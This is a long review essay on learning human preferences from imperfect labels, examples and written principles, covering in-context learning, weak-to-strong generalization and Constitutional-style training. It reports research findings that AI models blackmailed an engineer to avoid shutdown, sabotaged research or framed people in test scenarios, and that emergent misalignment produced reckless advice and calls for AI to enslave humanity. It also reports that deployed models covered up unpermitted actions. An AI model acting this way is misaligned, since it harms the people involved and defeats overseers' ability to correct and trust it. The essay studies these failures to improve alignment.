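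"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behavior, p(R). For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. The person might be perfectly rational and want exactly what she did. She might be perfectly *anti*-rational and want the opposite. Or she might have a planner that produces the same behavior whatever she wants, in which case her behavior is no evidence of her wants. Observing her for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even for an observer who can already predict everything she will do.

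When two theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, the three absurd explanations are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation also produces another explanation that is about as simple. A preference for simplicity therefore can't supply the prior that the learner needs.

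The absurd explanations can be short because they contain little beyond the behavior itself. A realistic account has to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that such an account takes a longer program. They conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that it can't derive these from behavior alone.

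People routinely make such assumptions, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. A language model has been trained on many examples of people calling a treatment outdated or admitting that they were misled, so it may be able to predict these judgments well. The theorem allows for this, but it implies that somebody still has to decide to treat those judgments as the standard, because the text alone can't settle whether they should be the standard.

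A learner can infer more about people's preferences if it assumes something about how they choose, though sometimes not much more. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning a task and whose average loss from bad choices shrinks toward zero. In general, her behavior reveals which action she prefers in each situation but not how she ranks the others.

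Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for an observer who sees a person choose repeatedly among options but never sees the outcomes. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, but the person mistakes half of its failures for successes. The option seems to her to succeed 70% of the time, so she behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. If the observer starts out 30% confident that she is biased, it will therefore remain 30% confident however many choices it sees.

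The observer may do better if it can intervene. Some people have confirmation bias, which in this model means that they discount failures more heavily the more confident they are. Biechy and colleagues have the observer make a favored option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while one with strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. They prove that a limited number of forced failures can tell the two apart with any desired reliability. The test can miss biases that don't depend on what the person already believes, such as always mistaking some successes for failures.

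A developer could try something similar with the medical raters by showing them the current dosage guidelines and checking whether their choices change. A change would be good evidence that they had been mistaken rather than committed to the old dosages. But this test requires someone who knows which guidelines are current.

### How far a slightly wrong error model misleads

No model of human error will be exact, so it matters whether a small inaccuracy does a little harm or a lot. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen. They study a program that infers a reward function from demonstrations using an assumed model of how people act. When actions can vary continuously, they construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose demonstrations lead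 the program to a badly wrong reward function, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

This person is contrived, because she departs from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data. Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result under an extra assumption. Roughly, the demonstrations have to become steadily less probable as the assumed reward moves away from the best-fitting one. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. Then

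expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error of the human model

where c measures how sharply the probability of the demonstrations falls. Halving the error of the human model halves the bound.

When Hong and colleagues simulated shortsighted, overconfident and inexperienced people, small errors in the assumed model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed too early. Hong and colleagues fitted a program to their play and treated it as the true human. As the assumed model moved from a near-perfect player toward this program, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate.

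This is compatible with the poor results that Chan and colleagues found when a program treated bias as noise, since that mistake isn't small. In the dosage example, the learner gives a 10% chance to something that happens every time. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their bound covers how close the inferred reward function is to the true one, not how well a system behaves after optimizing it. Some environments greatly amplify small differences between the two functions.

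*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learning a reward from comparisons in a partly hidden environment that the learner models imperfectly. The error in the learned reward comes partly from having a limited number of comparisons and partly from the faulty model. Collecting more comparisons reduces the first kind of error but doesn't by itself fix the model.

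### Where neural networks depart from Bayes' rule

One part of RLHF closely resembles the odds calculation. With a penalty like the one Ziegler and colleagues used, the ideal fine-tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where ρ is the original model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The original model acts as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the original model is 100 times as likely to give the current dosage as the outdated one, and β is 1, the outdated answer needs a reward 4.6 points higher to become equally likely. If β is 0.5, a reward 2.3 points higher is enough.

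*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses this formula to show that when the reward mixes real acceptability with a spurious feature that raters happened to favor, both raise an answer's probability in the same way. Weakening the penalty therefore amplifies both. But these odds compare answers to a single prompt, not rules, and actual training only approximates the ideal model.

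The comparison with a Bayesian learner is looser for what a network learns from the labels themselves. Nobody writes down the network's prior or lists the rules it might learn, so there is no known figure like 100 to 1. The nearest equivalent to a prior is how easily training can reach a given behavior from the pretrained parameters. A Bayesian learner also keeps every rule and weights each rule's prediction by that rule's probability, while training produces one set of parameters.

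Repeating or reordering the labels can also change what a network learns. A Bayesian learner counts each label once and reaches the same odds in any order. Developers often train a network on the same labels several times, and it may fit more of the raters' mistakes with each pass, so stopping early can keep it from learning some of them. Bad labels may also have more influence at the end of training than at the beginning.

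A network also doesn't have to learn one of two complete rules. It could follow current guidelines in general but memorize the outdated dosages in its training data. It could also learn the old rule for familiar drugs and apply it to new ones. Predicting which will happen with Bayes' rule requires a prior that nobody knows how to measure, so researchers have to train networks on labels with known mistakes and see what the networks learn.

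## Specifying a task by examples or written instructions

The easiest way for researchers to test the effect of known mistakes is to change the labels on a few examples in a prompt and compare the model's answers before and after.

Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fifth review with no label. In pretraining, the model learned to continue many lists, quizzes and tables whose entries follow a pattern, so it writes "positive" or "negative" after the fifth review, usually the right one. Researchers call this in-context learning.

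The examples can help through task recognition, by indicating which of its existing skills the model should use. A model trained on many reviews can already distinguish praise from complaint, so the examples only have to show that the prompt calls for this skill. They can also help through task learning, in which the model infers a new rule from the labels. If the reviews are labeled "foo" and "bar", nothing in pretraining connects either word with praise, so the model has to infer the connection from the examples. Wrong labels should do a lot of harm to task learning but little to task recognition.

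Both processes seem to occur in the same model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traced them to different attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Roughly, the recognition heads move the model's internal state toward the set of answers that suit the task, such as "positive" and "negative", and the learning heads then move it toward one answer in that set.

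### Random labels and flipped labels

The best-known evidence for recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They put sixteen labeled examples in a prompt, then replaced every label with one drawn at random from the possible answers. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets, but used only six of the datasets for the two largest models. Random labels generally lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points compared with correct ones. The average loss was 2.6 points for sorting texts into categories and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions.

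Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in several set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. A few examples are enough for that, and using more than eight improved performance little, whether the labels were correct or random.

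These errors were random, so they do not show that labels in a prompt can be wrong without consequence. Of sixteen random labels in a task with two possible answers, about eight fit the usual meaning of "positive" and about eight fit its reverse, so the model's prior determines its answer.

Flipped labels are different, because every praising review is labeled "negative" and every complaint "positive". In the earlier dosage calculation, each conflicting label multiplied the odds by nine. At that rate, sixteen flipped labels would multiply the odds for the reversed rule by nearly two quadrillion, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. Yet when Min and colleagues gave two of their smaller models only wrong labels, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of correct examples in three of four comparisons. In the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10%. Those models used the labels far less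 than a Bayesian learner would.

Larger models make more use of the examples in a prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compared models of several sizes from five families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. Small models ignored flipped labels and kept to the ordinary meanings of the words, while large ones could follow the flipped labels even though they may have learned those meanings more strongly in pretraining. Only sufficiently large models did well with labels like "foo" and "bar". *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the comparison with sixteen examples, flipping a growing share of the labels while still grading against the correct answers. The flipped labels again misled the larger models more.

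The better a model learns from its prompt, the more exposed it therefore is to mistakes in the prompt. A model that can learn an unusual but correct rule from sixteen examples can learn a wrong one in the same way. This ability also depends on later training. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out written requests, made models worse at following flipped labels. Further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability, although none of that training included flipped labels.

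Even so, the prior rarely disappears. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) tested LLaMA and Falcon models with as many examples as possible for each task. Models that could do a task with the normal labels usually did significantly worse when the labels were flipped. If they had simply been learning whatever rule the labels followed, they would have done equally well on both versions.

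### How many wrong examples it takes

More recent experiments show how the labels' influence grows relative to the prior's as the number of labels increases. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight datasets. In the flipped examples, each label was replaced with another according to a fixed rule. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, measured against the correct answers.

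| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| What is a news story about? (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

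On the film reviews, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. With eight, the model gave the correct answer 47% of the time and the flipped answer 53% of the time, so it followed the two rules about equally often. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples can't make small models reverse the meaning of a label. The steady decline in accuracy suggests that more examples might, although Krishna Kumar also cites earlier work in which small models struggled to do this even with hundreds.

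On the question-matching task, examples with flipped labels raised accuracy by 31 points. Without examples, the model did worse than a coin toss and had little understanding of what the prompt called for. The flipped examples helped it recognize the task, even though their labels pushed it toward wrong answers.

Other studies of flipped labels differ on how well small models learn them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, some with little more than a billion parameters, could learn flipped categories in tasks that depend on understanding a text in the prompt. It measured whether examples improved performance on the flipped task, and a model can improve without following the new rule reliably. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) swapped the answers "yes" and "no" in a puzzle where a model has to decide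 whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Examples in a prompt worked very badly, while fine-tuning on the swapped answers worked much better.

As in the dosage example, errors in worked solutions can do more damage when a prompt contains more of the same data. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) tested prompts containing problems with step-by-step solutions, some of which had faulty reasoning or a wrong final answer. With four or five solutions, the errors made almost no difference. With forty, faulty reasoning cut accuracy by about half on school mathematics problems and on questions about dates. A developer who tested only the short prompts would have concluded that the quality of the solutions didn't matter.

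Correct labels don't guarantee a good result either. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the example texts but made sure each label was still correct. This could substantially reduce accuracy on sentiment, logic and mathematics tasks, especially with smaller models and harder tasks. The result makes sense if examples also indicate what kind of cases to expect, as the results with unrelated sentences suggested. Someone choosing examples therefore has to judge both whether each answer is correct and whether the examples represent the task.

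### Harmful examples that form a pattern

Examples of bad advice can have a much wider effect than a wrong label on a film review, which at worst affects how a model classifies other reviews. In what researchers call emergent misalignment, a model learns bad behavior on one narrow subject and then behaves badly on unrelated ones. Researchers first saw this after fine-tuning, but examples in a prompt can also cause it.

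Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with reckless answers, either about money or about extreme sports, and then asked it 64 questions from a standard set on many subjects. The eight answers appeared either as examples of an assistant's replies, followed by a space for the next reply, or as extracts from documents to consult. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded the replies, and people checked a sample without knowing which version had produced each one.

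The harmful answers led to misaligned replies less than 1% of the time when presented as documents, but when presented as examples they raised the rate by 30 percentage points for the financial advice and 31.6 for the sports advice. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with ten sets of eight answers in each field, and the rate rose every time. It also rose when they counted only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, medicine or crime. Asked about loneliness after a move abroad, for example, the model with the reckless examples recommended cutting off the user's social support to force a "sink-or-swim" adjustment.

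Eight reckless answers can do harm when sixteen random labels do almost none because the reckless answers all follow one pattern, while random labels support no rule over its opposite. The model learned well in pretraining how a careless adviser talks, so the examples only have to indicate that this prompt calls for recklessness, and very few are enough. The reply that labels merely point at concepts the model already has also describes this experiment well, except that here the labels point at the wrong concept.

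Liu and colleagues also show that the effect depends on the model treating the examples as something to imitate. Calling them negative examples, or answers from someone else's case, removed the effect. Adding a request to continue in the same style restored it, raising the share of misaligned replies from 0% to 68% for documents about finance. The same request with safe documents of matching length produced no misaligned replies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain this, since a model that continues harmful behavior on request will behave harmfully.

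The effect also depends on the model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1, where the financial examples added about 11 points, and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. Several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, mostly because they refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect was strongest with two to eight financial examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often. So more examples of an error don't always strengthen its effect. A long run of reckless answers may help a model detect that something is wrong, which a long run of outdated but respectable dosages can't do.

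### Replacing examples with a few words

Liu and colleagues also removed the effect with a written instruction. They took four prompts in which an instruction made Gemini imitate the harmful answers, producing misaligned replies 40% to 56% of the time. They then added a system message, which is a developer's standing instruction to the model, marking those answers as untrusted evidence. With this message, none of the 105 replies to each prompt were misaligned. The message was short because the model had already learned how to treat untrusted evidence.

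A written instruction is the most efficient way to specify a task because the author can write a few words and rely on the model to know what they mean. In the dosage example, the five words "follow the current dosage guidelines" distinguish the intended rule from the raters' outdated one, which 10,000 labels from those raters couldn't do. The author doesn't have to know the right dose of any drug, as long as the model does.

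An instruction may also apply more widely than examples do. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned on harmful answers. The models behaved worse on new questions that were closer to the training data, as measured by the original model's internal activity. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance from the training data and bad behavior was −0.73. They found no such trend when they instead used a prompt to give a model an evil persona, presumably because the model had no examples to stay close to.

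Because an instruction applies broadly, a wrong one can cause errors in many cases, but examples can help correct it. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026), models estimated an unknown average from example numbers and a written description. One version of the prompt included a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the average could be any whole number from 100 to 999. With this warning, models that reasoned before answering relied less on the description if the examples contradicted it. With reasoning, four of the six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, predicted nearly as well as the study's reference method.

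The warning gave the models a hypothesis that the learner in the dosage example lacked, namely that the person supplying the information is mistaken. It also stated how often that happens and what to expect when it does. Few real prompts contain such an exact warning, and people who write a wrong instruction usually don't suspect that it's wrong.

### Training on written principles

Developers can use written principles in training as well as in prompts. Anthropic introduced an influential version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A model criticized and revised its own answers according to a short list of principles, and developers trained it on the revisions. A model then used the principles to compare pairs of answers, replacing human raters in judging harmfulness. People still wrote the principles, but they no longer had to apply them case by case.

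*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether principles generalize better than examples of good behavior. The Anthropic team wanted to fix a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios where a model worked on its own with email and other tools, it sometimes did something seriously wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The main tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 took that chance in 22% of runs.

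The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which an assistant always passed up the opportunity. In effect, every example was correctly labeled and closely resembled the test, yet the rate fell only to 15%. The team then generated new transcripts with extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant in these transcripts still passed up the opportunity, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of its choice. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

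A correct action is consistent with many rules. An assistant that ignores a chance to commit blackmail might object to blackmail, or it might be busy with its assigned task. An example that includes the assistant's reason rules out the second explanation. The same ambiguity lets "prefer the longer answer" fit a set of mostly correct labels, and an explanation can reduce it without adding another case. The comparison doesn't prove that reasons alone made the difference, since the extra instructions may have improved the transcripts in other ways.

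A third dataset also supports the idea. It contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave and why. The assistant itself faced no temptation and used no tools. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test. The model trained on the advice also did best on a broader automated check for misbehavior. Training on scenarios close to the test had improved results on this check less than it improved the test score.

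People wrote very little of this material. A model drafted each dilemma and the advice, then rewrote the advice after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. Leaving out the rewriting raised the rate of bad behavior from about 1% to 19%, nearly as high as before this training. The constitution was therefore most valuable as a standard for judging and improving answers, but using it this way requires good judgment. When the team used an existing reward model to select the best transcripts from its first dataset, the results were worse than with a simpler filter. Kutasov and colleagues think the reward model was poor at recognizing appropriate behavior in such scenarios.

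The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that act well, none of which mentioned the test scenarios. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### How far written principles carry over

These results come mainly from two older and smaller Claude models and a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations the tests don't cover, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards. Anthropic has used the methods in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5, so experience with those models gives some idea of how well the methods work in practice.

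That experience is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have also directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, because explaining the reasons for good behavior can generalize much better than demonstrating it and still not generalize well enough for a model that works in many new settings.

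One gap that Kutasov and colleagues found shows how a model can read a document differently from the people who wrote it. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" They had learned what the constitution says about Claude without fully applying it to themselves. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic meant the principles to apply whatever the model was called, but the model had partly tied its good behavior to a character named Claude.

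### What a written instruction asks of its author

Someone writing an instruction first has to choose words that pick out the intended rule, and the effects of those words are hard to predict. Kutasov and colleagues tried separate instructions about honesty, transparency, deference to people and respect for norms, among others, before finding that a combination worked best. They also told the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals, and placing that instruction before examples of good behavior in training reduced misbehavior afterward. Nobody could have ranked these instructions reliably by reading them, so the team had to train models and compare the results.

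The author also has to notice when the model has understood the words differently than intended. As with labels, most cases won't reveal this. A model that takes "current dosage guidelines" to mean the edition most common in its training text will give the right dose for every drug whose dose hasn't changed. To catch this, someone has to test a drug whose dose has changed and know, or look up, the new dose. Anthropic found the problem with names only because someone thought to change the name.

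Asking the model how it understands the instruction is an easier but weaker check, because a model could recite its constitution accurately without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this and found that models that recalled the constitution better also tended to commit less blackmail, so they were not merely memorizing the text. Reading a model's written reasoning may reveal a misunderstanding before it causes harm, but this is becoming less dependable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

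## Fine-tuning a strong model on flawed labels

A developer who can't state the rule they want, or who doubts that a model will apply it as intended, can fine-tune the model on labeled cases instead. Some labels will be wrong, but a capable model trained on a weaker labeler's answers often becomes more accurate than the labeler. This effect, called weak-to-strong generalization, is some of the best evidence that labels can be useful without all being right.

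### A weak model teaches a strong one

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The OpenAI team had no such systems to test, so they let a small language model play the part of the person. For each task, they followed three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on correct labels, then have it label new cases.
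2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the best result it can reach.

They then calculated the performance gap recovered, with the teacher's accuracy as the baseline. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would recover none of the gap.

Students beat their teachers in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an excuse is valid, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was tiny, and the largest students often recovered more than half. Burns and colleagues report that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was only slightly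 weaker, but almost none when it was very weak.

The third task was to train a reward model for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This task is the closest of the three to how developers use human judgments, so its result deserves more weight than the other two.

### What a student keeps from two equally accurate teachers

The dosage example shows how a student can correct some mistakes and copy others. Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions about treatments. The old and current dosage guidelines give opposite answers to 200 of them and agree on the other 800. The student learned both sets of guidelines in pretraining, and it adopts whichever set fits more of the labels.

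| Teacher's errors | Wrong on the 200 disputed dosages | Wrong on the other 800 | Labels that fit the current guidelines | Labels that fit the old guidelines | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 40 | 160 | 800 | 680 | 100% |
| Patterned | 200 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Mixed | 120 | 80 | 800 | 840 | 80% |

All three teachers are 80% accurate. The student drops all the scattered errors, because neither set of guidelines explains them, but keeps all the patterned ones. When trained on the mixed teacher's labels, it corrects the 80 scattered errors but extends the pattern to all 200 disputed dosages, of which the teacher got only 120 wrong.

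The outcome also depends on what the student knows. A student that had never learned the old guidelines, and couldn't work them out from the labels, would have no rule that fit the labels better than the current guidelines. It would answer every question correctly after training on any of the three sets. So knowledge that makes a student more capable can also make it better at copying a particular mistake.

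Burns and colleagues found the same contrast in a simplified experiment with science questions. They built teachers from a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce every mistake, and the student improved very little on its teachers. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the accuracy matched the teachers', the student did much better than its labels. In another test, all the teachers had the same error rate, but one was wrong on the longest questions. Students began copying that teacher's errors much sooner than those of real small models.

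### Inherited and filtered errors

Theorists have since worked out how much of a teacher's error reaches the student. The simplest version, which Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze, is a linear student. Its prediction is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, so it can reproduce only patterns that those features can express. The teacher's mean squared error then has two parts:

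teacher's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

The student reproduces the inherited part and can't express the filtered part. A is the error the student would have even if every label were correct, so the student beats its teacher only when the filtered part is larger than A.

Suppose that A is 2 and the teacher's error is 5. If the student inherits 1 of that 5 and filters out the other 4, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it inherits 4 and filters out 1, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, and using the teacher directly would have been better. Li and Cai give an example with the same totals, where the teachers' average error is 5 and the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

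This matters when choosing among several sources of labels, such as crowd workers, different AI judges and a few specialists. The usual methods give more weight to the most accurate source. Li and Cai prove that this can be far from the best weighting for the student, because a source with large errors that the student filters out may be more useful than one with small errors that the student inherits.

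A developer also can't find the best weighting just by studying the labels. Li and Cai construct two situations with different correct answers. Each teacher gives the same labels in both situations, and the students trained on those labels give the same answers in both. Yet training on the first teacher's labels produces a student that is worse than that teacher in one situation and better in the other. Any method that doesn't use correct labels must treat the two situations alike, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

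A few correct labels can be enough to resolve the remaining differences between the sources. The number of labels needed depends on how many differences remain, which is always fewer than the number of sources, and not on the size of the student. These results hold for linear students. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so the formula can't predict how much a particular model will inherit, but it does explain why one teacher can be much more useful than another that is equally accurate.

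### Stopping before the student learns the mistakes

A student that is able to reproduce its teacher's mistakes may still take a while to learn them. In the reward-modeling experiments, when the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen every label once, so repeated training on the same labels can't explain the fall. The student was learning how its teacher judged replies, including the teacher's errors.

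Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 points on the language questions. But they identified that moment by checking the student against correct answers, which they describe as cheating, since a developer with only weak labels couldn't do it. On the language questions, stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels gave only about a third of this gain.

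*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates the whole course of such training for a simple kind of network. The student starts with an error of 1, having learned nothing. Its error falls as it learns the strongest patterns in the labels, which mostly reflect the truth. Later it picks up weaker patterns that come from the teacher's limitations, and if training continues indefinitely, its error rises to exactly the teacher's. Stopping at the best time can reduce the student's error to roughly the square of the teacher's, but no lower, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error near 0.01. When the truth combines simple and complex patterns, the student may not get that far, because each pattern has a different best time to stop.

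Limiting the number of labels can have a similar effect. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student that are identical linear models and both train to completion. The student can still beat the teacher, but only if the number of teacher-labeled examples falls within a certain range. With too few, it doesn't learn enough of the truth, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's errors. They point to a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

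In these models, as in the dosage calculation, extra labels from the same source can make the result worse, but here the errors don't have to follow a recognizable rule like an outdated guideline. Teachers also pick up random error during their own training. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can filter out much of this random error, but that too many labels or too much training can bring it back.

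Developers can also change the training objective. Burns and colleagues added a term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of its teacher's mistakes, and in a few cases it agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

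The method gives the student's prior more influence, so it helps when the prior is good. It did little, or made results worse, when the student was only slightly stronger than the teacher. It also can't distinguish confidence based on knowledge from confidence based on a popular misconception.

Fine-tuning on flawed labels also made the right answers easier to find inside the student model, even though the labels taught it some mistakes. Burns and colleagues trained a simple classifier on correct labels to read answers from a model's internal activity, and it averaged 72% on a selection of the language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, which was higher than the score of the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training the classifier still required correct labels.

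### Choosing which labels to believe

Another approach is to remove wrong labels before training the student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's answers is correct. The network's input is the teacher's internal activity at the moment it finishes answering, not the answer itself. This activity can contain signs of an error that the answer doesn't show. The developer then trains the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

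The table compares students trained on the same number of labels from different sources. The first two rows give accuracy on general-knowledge questions and contest mathematics, and the last two give accuracy on chess puzzles.

| Task and models | Teacher | Student before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (OLMo2, 1B to 13B) | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
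| Mathematics (Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B) | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess (Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B) | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess (OLMo2, 1B to 13B) | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Selection made the biggest difference in the first row, where random weak labels were almost useless and trusted ones nearly matched correct labels. In mathematics, random labels already worked well, so there was little to gain. The OLMo2 chess student remained far behind the one trained on correct labels. Except in chess, the students started well ahead of their teachers, so much of the gain probably came from eliciting what the students already knew rather than from teaching them anything new.

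A Qwen3 student learned more chess from a weak teacher than from the official solutions, mostly because of the choice of puzzles. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the student still scored 43.6%. The official solutions were also imperfect. Of the trusted moves that the dataset counted as wrong, 66% led to a winning checkmate.

The method still needs correct labels to train the network that selects which labels to keep. For the knowledge questions, these correct labels came from a broad multiple-choice exam; for mathematics, from easier problems; and for chess, from other puzzles in the same collection. A network trained on one exam worked on others in the same format, but it became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. To decide how many labels to keep, a developer also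 needs a small set of correct labels from the new task. In one demonstration, a cutoff chosen this way kept 16% of the labels, and fewer than one in ten of those were wrong.

This greatly reduces the work people must do on tasks where they can check easier or similar cases. It helps less when the checkers share a mistake. For example, if the answer key used to train the network contains old dosages, the network will learn to rate labels that agree with them as reliable.

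Agreement between labelers is an easier way to decide which labels to trust, but it has the same weakness. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model that judges each step of an argument about how genes affect one another. They sorted the labels by whether several automated judges agreed on a step and whether the judges also agreed on similar steps. A model trained on a balanced selection performed competitively with fewer labels. They warn that a model trained on all the labels, without selection, may reproduce the judges' systematic errors. But five judges who had all learned the old dosages would agree with one another on every similar case. The automated judges also relied on the correct final answer to each question, although nobody had checked the steps.

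### Wrong examples that change behavior elsewhere

Wrong labels can teach a student more than the mistakes they contain. They can also cause emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior to unrelated tasks, which reckless examples in a prompt caused in Gemini. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the original experiment, which they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026), the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of unrelated questions, up from 0%. Some recommended that AI enslave humanity.

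The purpose of the code mattered as well as its content. In the 2025 version, *Emergent Misalignment*, the effect disappeared when the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was just as flawed, but it no longer suggested that the assistant would harm its users.

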